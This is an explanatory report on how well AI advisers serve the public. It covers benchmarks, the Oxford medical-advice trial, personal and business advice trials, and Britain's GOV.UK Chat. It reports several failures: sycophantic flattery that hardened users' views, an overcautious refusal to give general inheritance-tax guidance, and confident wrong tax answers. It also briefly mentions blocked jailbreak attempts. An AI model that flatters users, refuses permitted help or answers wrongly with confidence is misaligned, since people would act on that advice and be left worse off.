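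The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models from autumn 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model advised each household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts unchanged. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answers differed between the two years, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so these models would have done well on a conventional consistency test.

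If someone with $100,000 ticks the neighbouring box because of the morning's news, the advice may therefore shift by some $30,000. But some response is right, because the answer does contain information about the client. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a standard formula from the theory of psychological tests:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation between the two interviews (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other known facts predict (0.21). This gives λ ≈ 0.33, so when the answer moves by one level, the adviser should move its estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level. By this standard the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

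That factor depends on the assumption that the advice a model gives when told that the answer is very reliable shows how attitude should affect advice by that model's standards. It also depends on treating every change of answer as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and must have changed some people's minds. If the true reliability were 0.68, the factor would drop to between 1.4 and 1.8. The swing does not depend on these assumptions, and it was about as large with data from a Swiss and German study that repeated its question after six months, with no crisis in between.

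The swing was twice as large for clients under 40 as for those over 60 (20 points versus 10). Younger clients changed their answers more often, and each of their changes also shifted the models' advice more, partly because the models capped the stock share for older clients.

Warning the models that the client's answer was unreliable made most of them give steadier advice, but it also moved the advice for all clients towards a generic middle. Clients who had refused all risk were told to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. Asking the client worked much better in a scripted test, where the adviser pointed out that the answer had changed and asked about it. If the client said the change was a mistake, the swing in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and if the client said it was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as before. This is a best case, since the script supplied the question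 and a clear reply. Bakshi and colleagues do not claim that human advisers are steadier, and they did not measure whether anyone lost money.

### Comfort in place of help

An answer can be accurate and kind and still leave out what the person asked for. For example, someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings might ask what to do first. A reply that says "Take time to process this, you are not alone" but never mentions claiming unemployment benefit is a poor one. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) call this failure goal displacement and measure it with a deletion test. Raters imagine the reply without its purely supportive sentences and fail it if what remains is thin or nearly empty.

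Researchers wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models by hand. In 130 of the scenarios, a fact such as a missed deadline ruled out the obvious answer, and in half of these the user was also distressed. Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed 37.7% of the 130. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 failed none, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 0.8%. The failure rate of OpenAI's cheaper models fell from 32.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 2.3% (GPT-5.4-mini). The leading companies' models now rarely fail in this way. The problem could return if a government or company chose a small open model to save money, because all seven open models outside the top tier failed between 5% and 38% of the time.

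The opposite mistake has been more persistent. In 35 scenarios the user wanted only to be heard, but several models offered solutions. The seven strongest models did so in 8.2% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 22.9%, although it had failed none of the practical scenarios.

Goal displacement and sycophancy seldom occurred together, though they may look alike. In a separate set of 80 replies to complex questions, raters found 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, with only 3 that were both. A model can flatter a user's plan and still point out the fact that will make it fail. The benchmark measures only whether a reply has substance, so a reply full of confident, practical but wrong instructions would pass.

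### Predicting what will happen

To recommend one option over another, an adviser has to predict where each would lead. The best human comparison is superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites results from Metaculus, a website that scores people and models on the same questions. Top professional forecasters score 36. By the blog's estimate, the best AI systems scored about 31 in July 2026 and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would match the professionals around the end of the year.

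Direct contests between people and AI are just as close. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions such as who will win an election, people took the first two places and a system from the startup Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th partway through the summer Cup. Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup and a 95% chance of winning a Cup before 2030.

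Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability metrics, predict that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Even if they are right, an adviser that matched the best people would forecast far better than most human advisers.

Unlike ordinary chatbots, though, these systems guide a model through a long research process, and a single forecast cost Astral Codex Ten $8. Tournaments also use precisely worded questions about public events, most of which are settled within months. Lucy, by contrast, would want to know how she would manage in five years if she drew less from her pension now. News reports don't cover her finances, and whichever option she chooses, nobody will find out how the other would have turned out. There is also little evidence either way on how well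 AI systems forecast distant events. Two AI systems put the chance that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%, but nobody can score these forecasts for 14 years.

### Leaked questions and AI graders

A model may have seen the test questions, or answers to them, in its training text. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore reworded every Reddit post, and their scoring guides rarely relied on advice found on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues repeated their comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, written after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o again beat the top human comment, though this time three of the researchers did the rating. The financial audit is less affected because its questions have no right answer to memorise. Forecasting tests avoid the problem if the events have not happened yet. The problem will get worse for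 the triage and goal-displacement tests because their questions are now public, and a later model may do better just because its developer trained it on them.

Marking tens of thousands of answers by hand is too expensive for most teams, so they have another language model do it, which also makes errors. In HelpBench, the AI grader's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on facts but only 0.78 on delivery, such as tone. The grader was a Gemini model, another Gemini model had drafted some of the scoring guides, and Gemini models were among those tested. A GPT model still scored highest, so there is no sign of gross favouritism. Ariel and Laban found AI graders too weak to use for their main results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two independent human raters agreed at 0.79 on how far comfort had replaced help, while the AI graders agreed with them at only 0.49.

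Some of what a triage test counts as a model's error reflects a difference of opinion between doctors, rather than a grader misreading the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to re-examine 15 disputed triage answers. The doctor agreed with at least one of the two AI graders about what each answer literally recommended, but the doctor's own choice of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases.

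### The missing user

Tests without human users are useful for finding gaps in a model's knowledge and seeing how its advice changes when one detail changes. Researchers can give a model the same case twice and change only the patient's race or sex, which is impossible with a real patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of either, but their sample was too small to rule out a difference that would matter.

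However, the models in these tests receive cases that are already written up. Meiklejohn and colleagues kept only posts with enough context to answer in a single reply, and the triage texts give exact durations and organised histories that few patients would produce. People also misunderstand or ignore advice. In an Oxford trial, models working alone identified medical conditions far more often than members of the public using the same models.

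Testing only the first reply can also be unfair to the model. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text triage answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a direct question. A doctor would do much the same, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose longer tests in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, as the financial audit did with its single question. However, a real client may not know whether the first answer was a mistake, as a scripted client always does.

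## Experiments in which members of the public take AI advice

Researchers can test whether a model's advice leaves people better off by randomly giving some people the model and others something else, then comparing the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this with 1,298 British adults who had to decide what to do about an illness. The people with a chatbot decided no better than the people without one.

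### The Oxford medical-advice trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so participants had to work out what mattered medically. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case.

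Participants played the patient, chose a health service on a five-step scale (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance), and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers). People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

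When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models, which means it succeeded a little under half the time.

The choice of health service matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. In every chatbot group, fewer than 44.2% of answers chose the right service, and none of these groups differed significantly from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction. People tended to choose a less urgent service than they needed, with or without a chatbot.

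The contrast between 95% and 34% makes the loss look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was on the doctors' list, so longer lists were more likely to succeed, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models were also much worse at choosing the right service, which they did only 56.3% of the time when working alone. Participants scored about 13 points lower on that question, but even one who received and followed the model's own answer every time would have chosen the wrong service in more than four cases out of ten.

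### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched every conversation for the conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, which shows at what stage the correct ones disappeared.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
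| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the participant, and at least 34 more were lost after the model had mentioned one. Fixing only the first problem would therefore leave most of the loss.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Lucy, the pensioner with the heating payment, could easily do the same by asking about "my pension" and mentioning only her State Pension. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether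 stress could explain the symptoms, which left the model little room to suggest other causes.

The models made their own mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single unimportant term in the message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

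Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail is medically important, which partly justifies the different advice, but a doctor would have asked the other patient how the headache began.

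Participants then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose only slightly better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that the AI had seemed "pretty confident". Others did better. One participant's chatbot at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant steered it to the right answer.

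Laypeople seem to have trouble judging medical answers even when they have no decision to make. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found clear differences in accuracy and completeness. Ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. The sample is tiny, but the result fits one from the Oxford trial, in which people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions.

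Training helps at this stage, though less than one might hope. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. This was not a randomised comparison, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and the model's most persuasive errors may have come with better sources. The result is still a warning for any adviser that relies on links to earn users' trust, because few members of the public would check a source more carefully than a physician.

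### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a medical model on exam questions before releasing it. Bean and colleagues tested each model on 236 questions about the ten conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores had almost no correlation with the results of the people who had used them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

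The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, using a second language model to play the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people scored only two to three points higher, and for naming conditions the two groups' scores were unrelated.

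One likely reason is that a model playing a patient describes the case fully and uses the reply sensibly, both of which people found hard.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes the missing stage as a "preformulation gap", the distance between a vague, played-down or misframed worry and a problem a clinician can work with. It proposes scoring models on whether they ask key questions first, correct unsafe plans, judge urgency under uncertainty and leave a usable summary for whoever sees the patient next. Informal wording alone seems to be less of an obstacle. In an early experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, five models were right 70.1% of the time on cases written in a patient's style and 63.6% on the same cases in exam form, though the patient-style messages still contained the relevant facts.

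### Old models, invented illnesses and low stakes

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not hold for newer ones. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI replied, correctly, that its current models are significantly better at health questions and that it had since phased out the one in the trial. Newer models might have chosen the right service more often, since GPT-4o alone did so in only 64.7% of cases. But GPT-4o alone already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped there. A newer model would have to ask better questions, give more consistent answers and make its main recommendation harder to miss. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the model's medical knowledge and what users get from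 it.

Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may question a chatbot differently about an invented illness than about their own. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without rereading a description, and can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover. But the participants had every relevant fact in writing, and they were neither in pain nor frightened. A real patient might play down a symptom out of embarrassment or forget when it started.

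Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they received £2.25 each and nobody's health depended on the answer. This helps explain why all four groups scored poorly, but it explains less well why the chatbot groups did no better than the control group, which had the same conditions and pay. Low effort could still have hurt the chatbot users more, because a chatbot needs a proper description rather than the two words that are enough for a web search.

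The trial's control condition is also out of date. In 2024, few search results included an AI-written summary. If the trial were repeated today, control participants told to use their normal sources would often read a language model's answer too, so the trial would partly compare one way of using AI with another.

### Trials with better questions and real patients

Several later trials have tried to improve how the AI converses with users. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared a "Wayfinding AI", built at Google to ask for missing details, with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model it was based on. In the main experiment, 130 Americans asked both systems a health question of their own, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked at least one specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, against 8.0% for the ordinary model. Conversations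 about symptoms lasted 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the ordinary model. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which system to use next time.

In the interviews that preceded this experiment, whether testers replied to the AI's questions depended heavily on layout. An early version put its questions before any answer, and all ten testers replied to them. A later version gave long answers with the questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten testers replied directly. One tester had taken the questions for rhetorical ones. The researchers then moved the answers to a separate column, so the main conversation contained only the questions, and people began to reply again. The researchers did not measure whether anyone reached a correct conclusion, and they told participants not to act on what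 they read.

Google has since tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that guides people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the plain chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The survey came straight after the conversation, so it didn't measure how the appointment went.

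Other researchers have studied real patients in clinics, so the objection about invented illnesses does not apply. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that took medical histories by text chat from people with urgent complaints at an American primary care practice. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it could not see the patients' records.

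The strongest result comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a trial at two hospitals in western China. It involved 2,069 patients or their carers who were waiting to see one of 111 specialists. Two-thirds, chosen at random, first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating this 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without the chatbot. Doctors rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 for usefulness in coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the reports on other patients, which contained only age and sex.

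Staff helped half of the chatbot users, which made no measurable difference. The time saving also held across levels of education, in a group where 15% had no more than primary schooling. These results came from GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model in the Oxford trial. The Chinese chatbot did better because its task was easier. It led the conversation and a specialist judged the result, whereas the Oxford participants had to do both themselves.

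It may also be possible to teach people to use AI advisers better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces a medical chatbot and showed a random half of them video lessons of up to 30 seconds on how to start, steer and finish a conversation. Evaluators read the conversations and scored how well people understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), and rural participants gained less than urban ones. Even with the lessons, the average was below the developers' pre-trial target of 3.5. Because everyone had the chatbot, the trial did not test whether it was better than a doctor, a website or nothing.

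These trials suggest that good design can recover much of the information users leave out. There is much less evidence that people have become better at picking the right advice out of a reply that no doctor has seen. None of the trials repeated the Oxford task with a newer model, so they do not show how far the gap found in that task has narrowed.

### Personal advice and later well-being

Outside medicine there is often no correct answer to score advice against, so researchers ask whether people followed it and how they fared. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran such a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.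 Everyone answered questions about mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o gives advice even to users who have not raised a problem. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% followed the advice, as did over 60% of those for whom the recommended step was costly or hard to reverse. Giving the model personal information beforehand slightly raised the overall share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

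The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better for other reasons.

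Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm. About 6–8% of participants crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety between the two sessions, at nearly the same rate in every group. A filter blocked harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one reply that reviewers considered potentially harmful. That rate is low for a trial, but among 52 million people it would mean about half a million receiving such a reply after one conversation each.

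This is weaker evidence against AI advice than it may seem. A person who follows good advice to start looking for another job may be more anxious three weeks later but better off after a year. The trial also did not compare AI advice with advice from a friend or counsellor, or with no conversation at all. It does show that people act on what a chatbot tells them, at least by their own account, so they would often act on mistaken personal advice.

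### Business advice in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya used a more objective measure of success, the revenues and profits of small firms. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that they recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes. From May to November 2023, a randomly chosen half could consult an adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, the country's dominant messaging service. These owners asked about their own businesses, with their own money at stake. Four in five participants in the experiment had never used a generative AI tool.

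The trial, published in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable effect on average. In the working paper, Otis and co-authors report that owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15% with the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. The difference between the two effects was 0.27 standard deviations, which is modest but would matter to someone living on the income from a small business.

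The researchers could not explain the difference by the questions the owners asked or the replies they received. The two groups differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. This resembles the last stage of the Oxford trial, where the right answer was on the screen and the participant passed over it, but here the decisions were real and took place over several months. This is a particular problem for a public adviser. If the stronger half of the population gains and the weaker half loses, the average effect can be zero while the people who most need advice end up worse off, and an operator that looks only at averages would not notice.

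### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can affect a person's judgement even when the reply contains no false statement. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot. Some talked to a version that took their side and others to a version that did not.

After the conversation, participants who used the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.06 points (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.30). They were less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points (0.25 to 0.78). They nevertheless trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, by 0.51 points.

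These results are judgements and intentions recorded just after one conversation, and the flattering version was deliberately designed to flatter. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggested that a mildly flattering chatbot may still be better than none. Luettgau and colleagues found no link between a model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice, but people did follow it more often when the conversation contained more flattery.

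*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on moral advice in which participants seldom adopted a chatbot's recommendations when they came with bad reasons. This protects people only from errors they can notice, and language models usually give fluent reasons even when their advice is wrong.

### Limits of short trials

Together these trials show that an AI system can take a useful medical history from ordinary patients and that people will act on AI advice. None shows that a general chatbot helps unsupervised members of the public make better medical decisions than a search engine does. A population-wide adviser is therefore feasible but unproven, and trials that last an hour or a few weeks cannot provide some of the evidence needed to prove it.

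In most of these experiments people had one or two conversations with an unfamiliar system, whereas users of a public adviser would come back for years. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation. The trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed one as small as the four-point rise in advice-following that Luettgau and colleagues found. But if five days are enough to change how people see a chatbot, results from first-time users may not hold for regular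 ones. During a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model heightened the emotion in some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study.

Much of the research does not observe behaviour. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that the experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's medical advice or seek care relied largely on stated intentions. Even Luettgau and colleagues, who waited several weeks, had to rely on participants' own reports of what they had done.

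No trial has had enough participants to detect rare harms. If 2,000 people used an adviser in a trial and none came to serious harm, the rule of three would show only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1 in 670. Among 52 million users, a rate just under that limit would mean about 78,000 cases.

Recruitment also leaves out some of the people a public service has to reach. The Oxford participants were English-speaking members of a paid-research website who were used to online forms. Li and colleagues found problems that such a sample could not reveal when they ran a pilot in rural China, in the mountains around Sichuan and Chongqing. Only four of ten people could finish a consultation, because the network was too poor. The developers had to add offline functions and reduce the chatbot's data use before they could begin the trial.

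Finally, the models change faster than researchers can publish. The *Nature Medicine* article on the Oxford trial appeared sixteen months after the trial's last conversation. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi compares the testing he wants for AI systems to clinical trials of new medicines. But a medicine is still the same substance when its trial is published, while an AI adviser would need a new trial with each major version. Repeating the trial is less daunting than it sounds, because Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, data and code, and they paid participants roughly £3,000 in total.

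## Advisers that governments have put into service

A government service has to answer anyone who opens it, every day, so it should provide evidence of dependable operation that short trials with selected participants cannot. But most governments have published little about how well their services work. The main exception is Britain's GOV.UK Chat, whose developers have described nearly every stage of its history.

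### GOV.UK Chat from prototype to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of its AI chatbot in July 2023. The chatbot initially used the same technology as ChatGPT and later switched to Anthropic's Claude models (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). Nearly 70% of the people who tried the early version found it useful, but GDS concluded from these tests that the chatbot had to become safer and more accurate.

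The Government Digital Service (GDS) reported the results of two later public pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). From 2024, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In 2025, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks using a test version of the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% when first measured to 90%, which GDS attributes to its data scientists and better underlying models. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope, helped by a new ability to ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The newest models were more powerful but slower, and GDS prioritised accuracy, although test users were more satisfied when answers came faster.

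The evidence on what users thought is weaker. GDS reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but it lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot. The percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. If they come from those responses, either could easily be off by ten points.

GDS also counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply), and the chatbot's guardrails stopped all of them. By the rule of three, this suggests fewer than about 0.6% of such attempts would succeed. The figure applies only to attempts as skilful as those in the pilots, and only if GDS noticed every attempt.

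The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That is about 300 questions a day, from roughly 1.4% of the 563,000 people who had registered for the app by launch. If 10% of the answers had some flaw, that is about 30 a day, few enough for staff to read every one.

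The government wants the chatbot to do much more. Some of its call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and officials think the chatbot could handle up to half of them. Fifty thousand questions a day would be over 160 times the early traffic, and nobody could read all the answers.

### How the chatbot handles a question

Before any question arrives, GDS removes pages that contain personal information, gives priority to authoritative, current ones, and splits each page along its headings. If a person with a pension of £33,000 then asks whether they have to give back their heating payment, the passage about the income limit is still attached to the heading that explains which payment it concerns.

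The question then goes through the first guardrail and the model that sorts messages. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. Otherwise it searches by meaning, so "heating payment" can lead to pages about the Winter Fuel Payment. It then reorders the results by type of document, because a current guide is usually a better source than an old announcement.

The model that writes the answer receives the best passages with their headings and page descriptions. Its instructions are to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it uses. If the passages cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance. The second guardrail then checks the draft, which is one reason users have to wait for the whole answer instead of watching it appear word by word. Test users liked the word-by-word version, but GDS would have to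 redesign some guardrails to offer it.

GDS judges the chatbot by six criteria. The failures in the last column are invented, to show how each criterion would apply to the heating payment question.

| Criterion | What GDS requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages found | It adds a rule the model learned in training |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains how to claim the payment |
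| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives the limit as £30,000 |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It omits that other income counts |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives a different answer the next day |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It makes a joke about pensioners |

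Each new version had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. GDS checked this with automatic tests, partly graded by another language model, and by having specialists read conversations. The AI Security Institute helped attack the system before launch, and software now monitors the live service and flags possible problems for staff to review.

GDS does not write fixes for individual questions, because the guidance covers too many subjects for that to work. This limits its ability to correct a mistake for everyone at once. An official can correct an error on a GOV.UK page the same day, but when the model gives a wrong answer from a correct page, everyone who asks has to wait for a general improvement.

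### What "90% accurate" means

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question, so the 10% includes omissions as well as false statements, and most of these answers may have done no harm. The 10% also leaves out questions the chatbot did not answer. If it is a share of the answers given, then out of every 100 questions within the chatbot's scope, about 79 get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none.

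GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no scores for those assistants. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The pilot results include no comparison with call-centre staff.

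GDS made the chatbot easier to test by not having it give advice, since no official page could confirm a recommendation about how Lucy should draw her pension. This also left out the part of an adviser's job that depends most on personal circumstances. Some pilot users wanted that part and asked to speak to an adviser who could see their records. GDS hopes eventually to pass such users to the right department within the same conversation.

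### Tests by tax specialists and journalists

Keeping information separate from advice has proved difficult. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test in the launch month in which the tax charity asked the question about a £33,000 pension and a heating payment. The chatbot replied that the user did not need to give the payment back. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but wrong if they also receive, say, £3,000 from savings or rent. The chatbot then suggested checking total income against the limit, but someone who read only the first sentence would have missed this.

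GDS had enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions, and one about other income would have been enough, but it didn't ask. By answering "no", it applied the rule to a person whose circumstances it had not checked, which a human adviser would call advice.

In the most serious error LITRG found, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. An owner who bought a second home for £150,000 and gave it away when it was worth £250,000 could owe tax on the £100,000 gain without having received any money. Many people would ask about this only once, shortly before making a gift they could not easily reverse.

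Other answers were good. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest required a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold, warned that other factors could still require a return, and explained how the government would otherwise collect the tax. LITRG thought accuracy on its tax questions was below 90%, but its sample was small and it did not report an exact rate.

In Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, a reporter asked how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer after several attempts, even after rewording the question as the chatbot had suggested. The chatbot was too cautious here, although it had not been cautious enough with the pensioner. GOV.UK has plenty of general guidance on inheritance tax, including the rules on gifts, which the chatbot could have shared without advising her.

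The chatbot's answer to her question about rental income was correct but incomplete. It mentioned the £1,000 tax-free allowance, but not that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also left out Making Tax Digital, the new reporting rules for landlords and self-employed people above an income threshold. When she asked about those rules directly, the chatbot gave a detailed answer with dates and thresholds, but she had to know about the rules already to get it. Lucy would likewise have to know about the five benefits that cancel the charge before she could ask about them.

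Dan Neidle, a tax specialist who founded Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his right to tax-free childcare. According to LBC, it said he would still qualify because the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, parents lose the benefit when their income goes over £100,000. A rise to exactly that amount would not by itself have disqualified him, but someone with that salary who believed there was no limit and then earned £500 in interest could have lost the whole benefit.

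These testers chose hard questions and reported the worst answers, so their results can't be used to work out an error rate. The results do show that the 10% includes some false statements that could cost people a lot of money. GDS relies on users to check the answers, which makes the links to official pages the main safeguard against such errors. Android users who navigate with an external keyboard lacked that safeguard. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that they could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers, according to the government's accessibility statement of March 2026.

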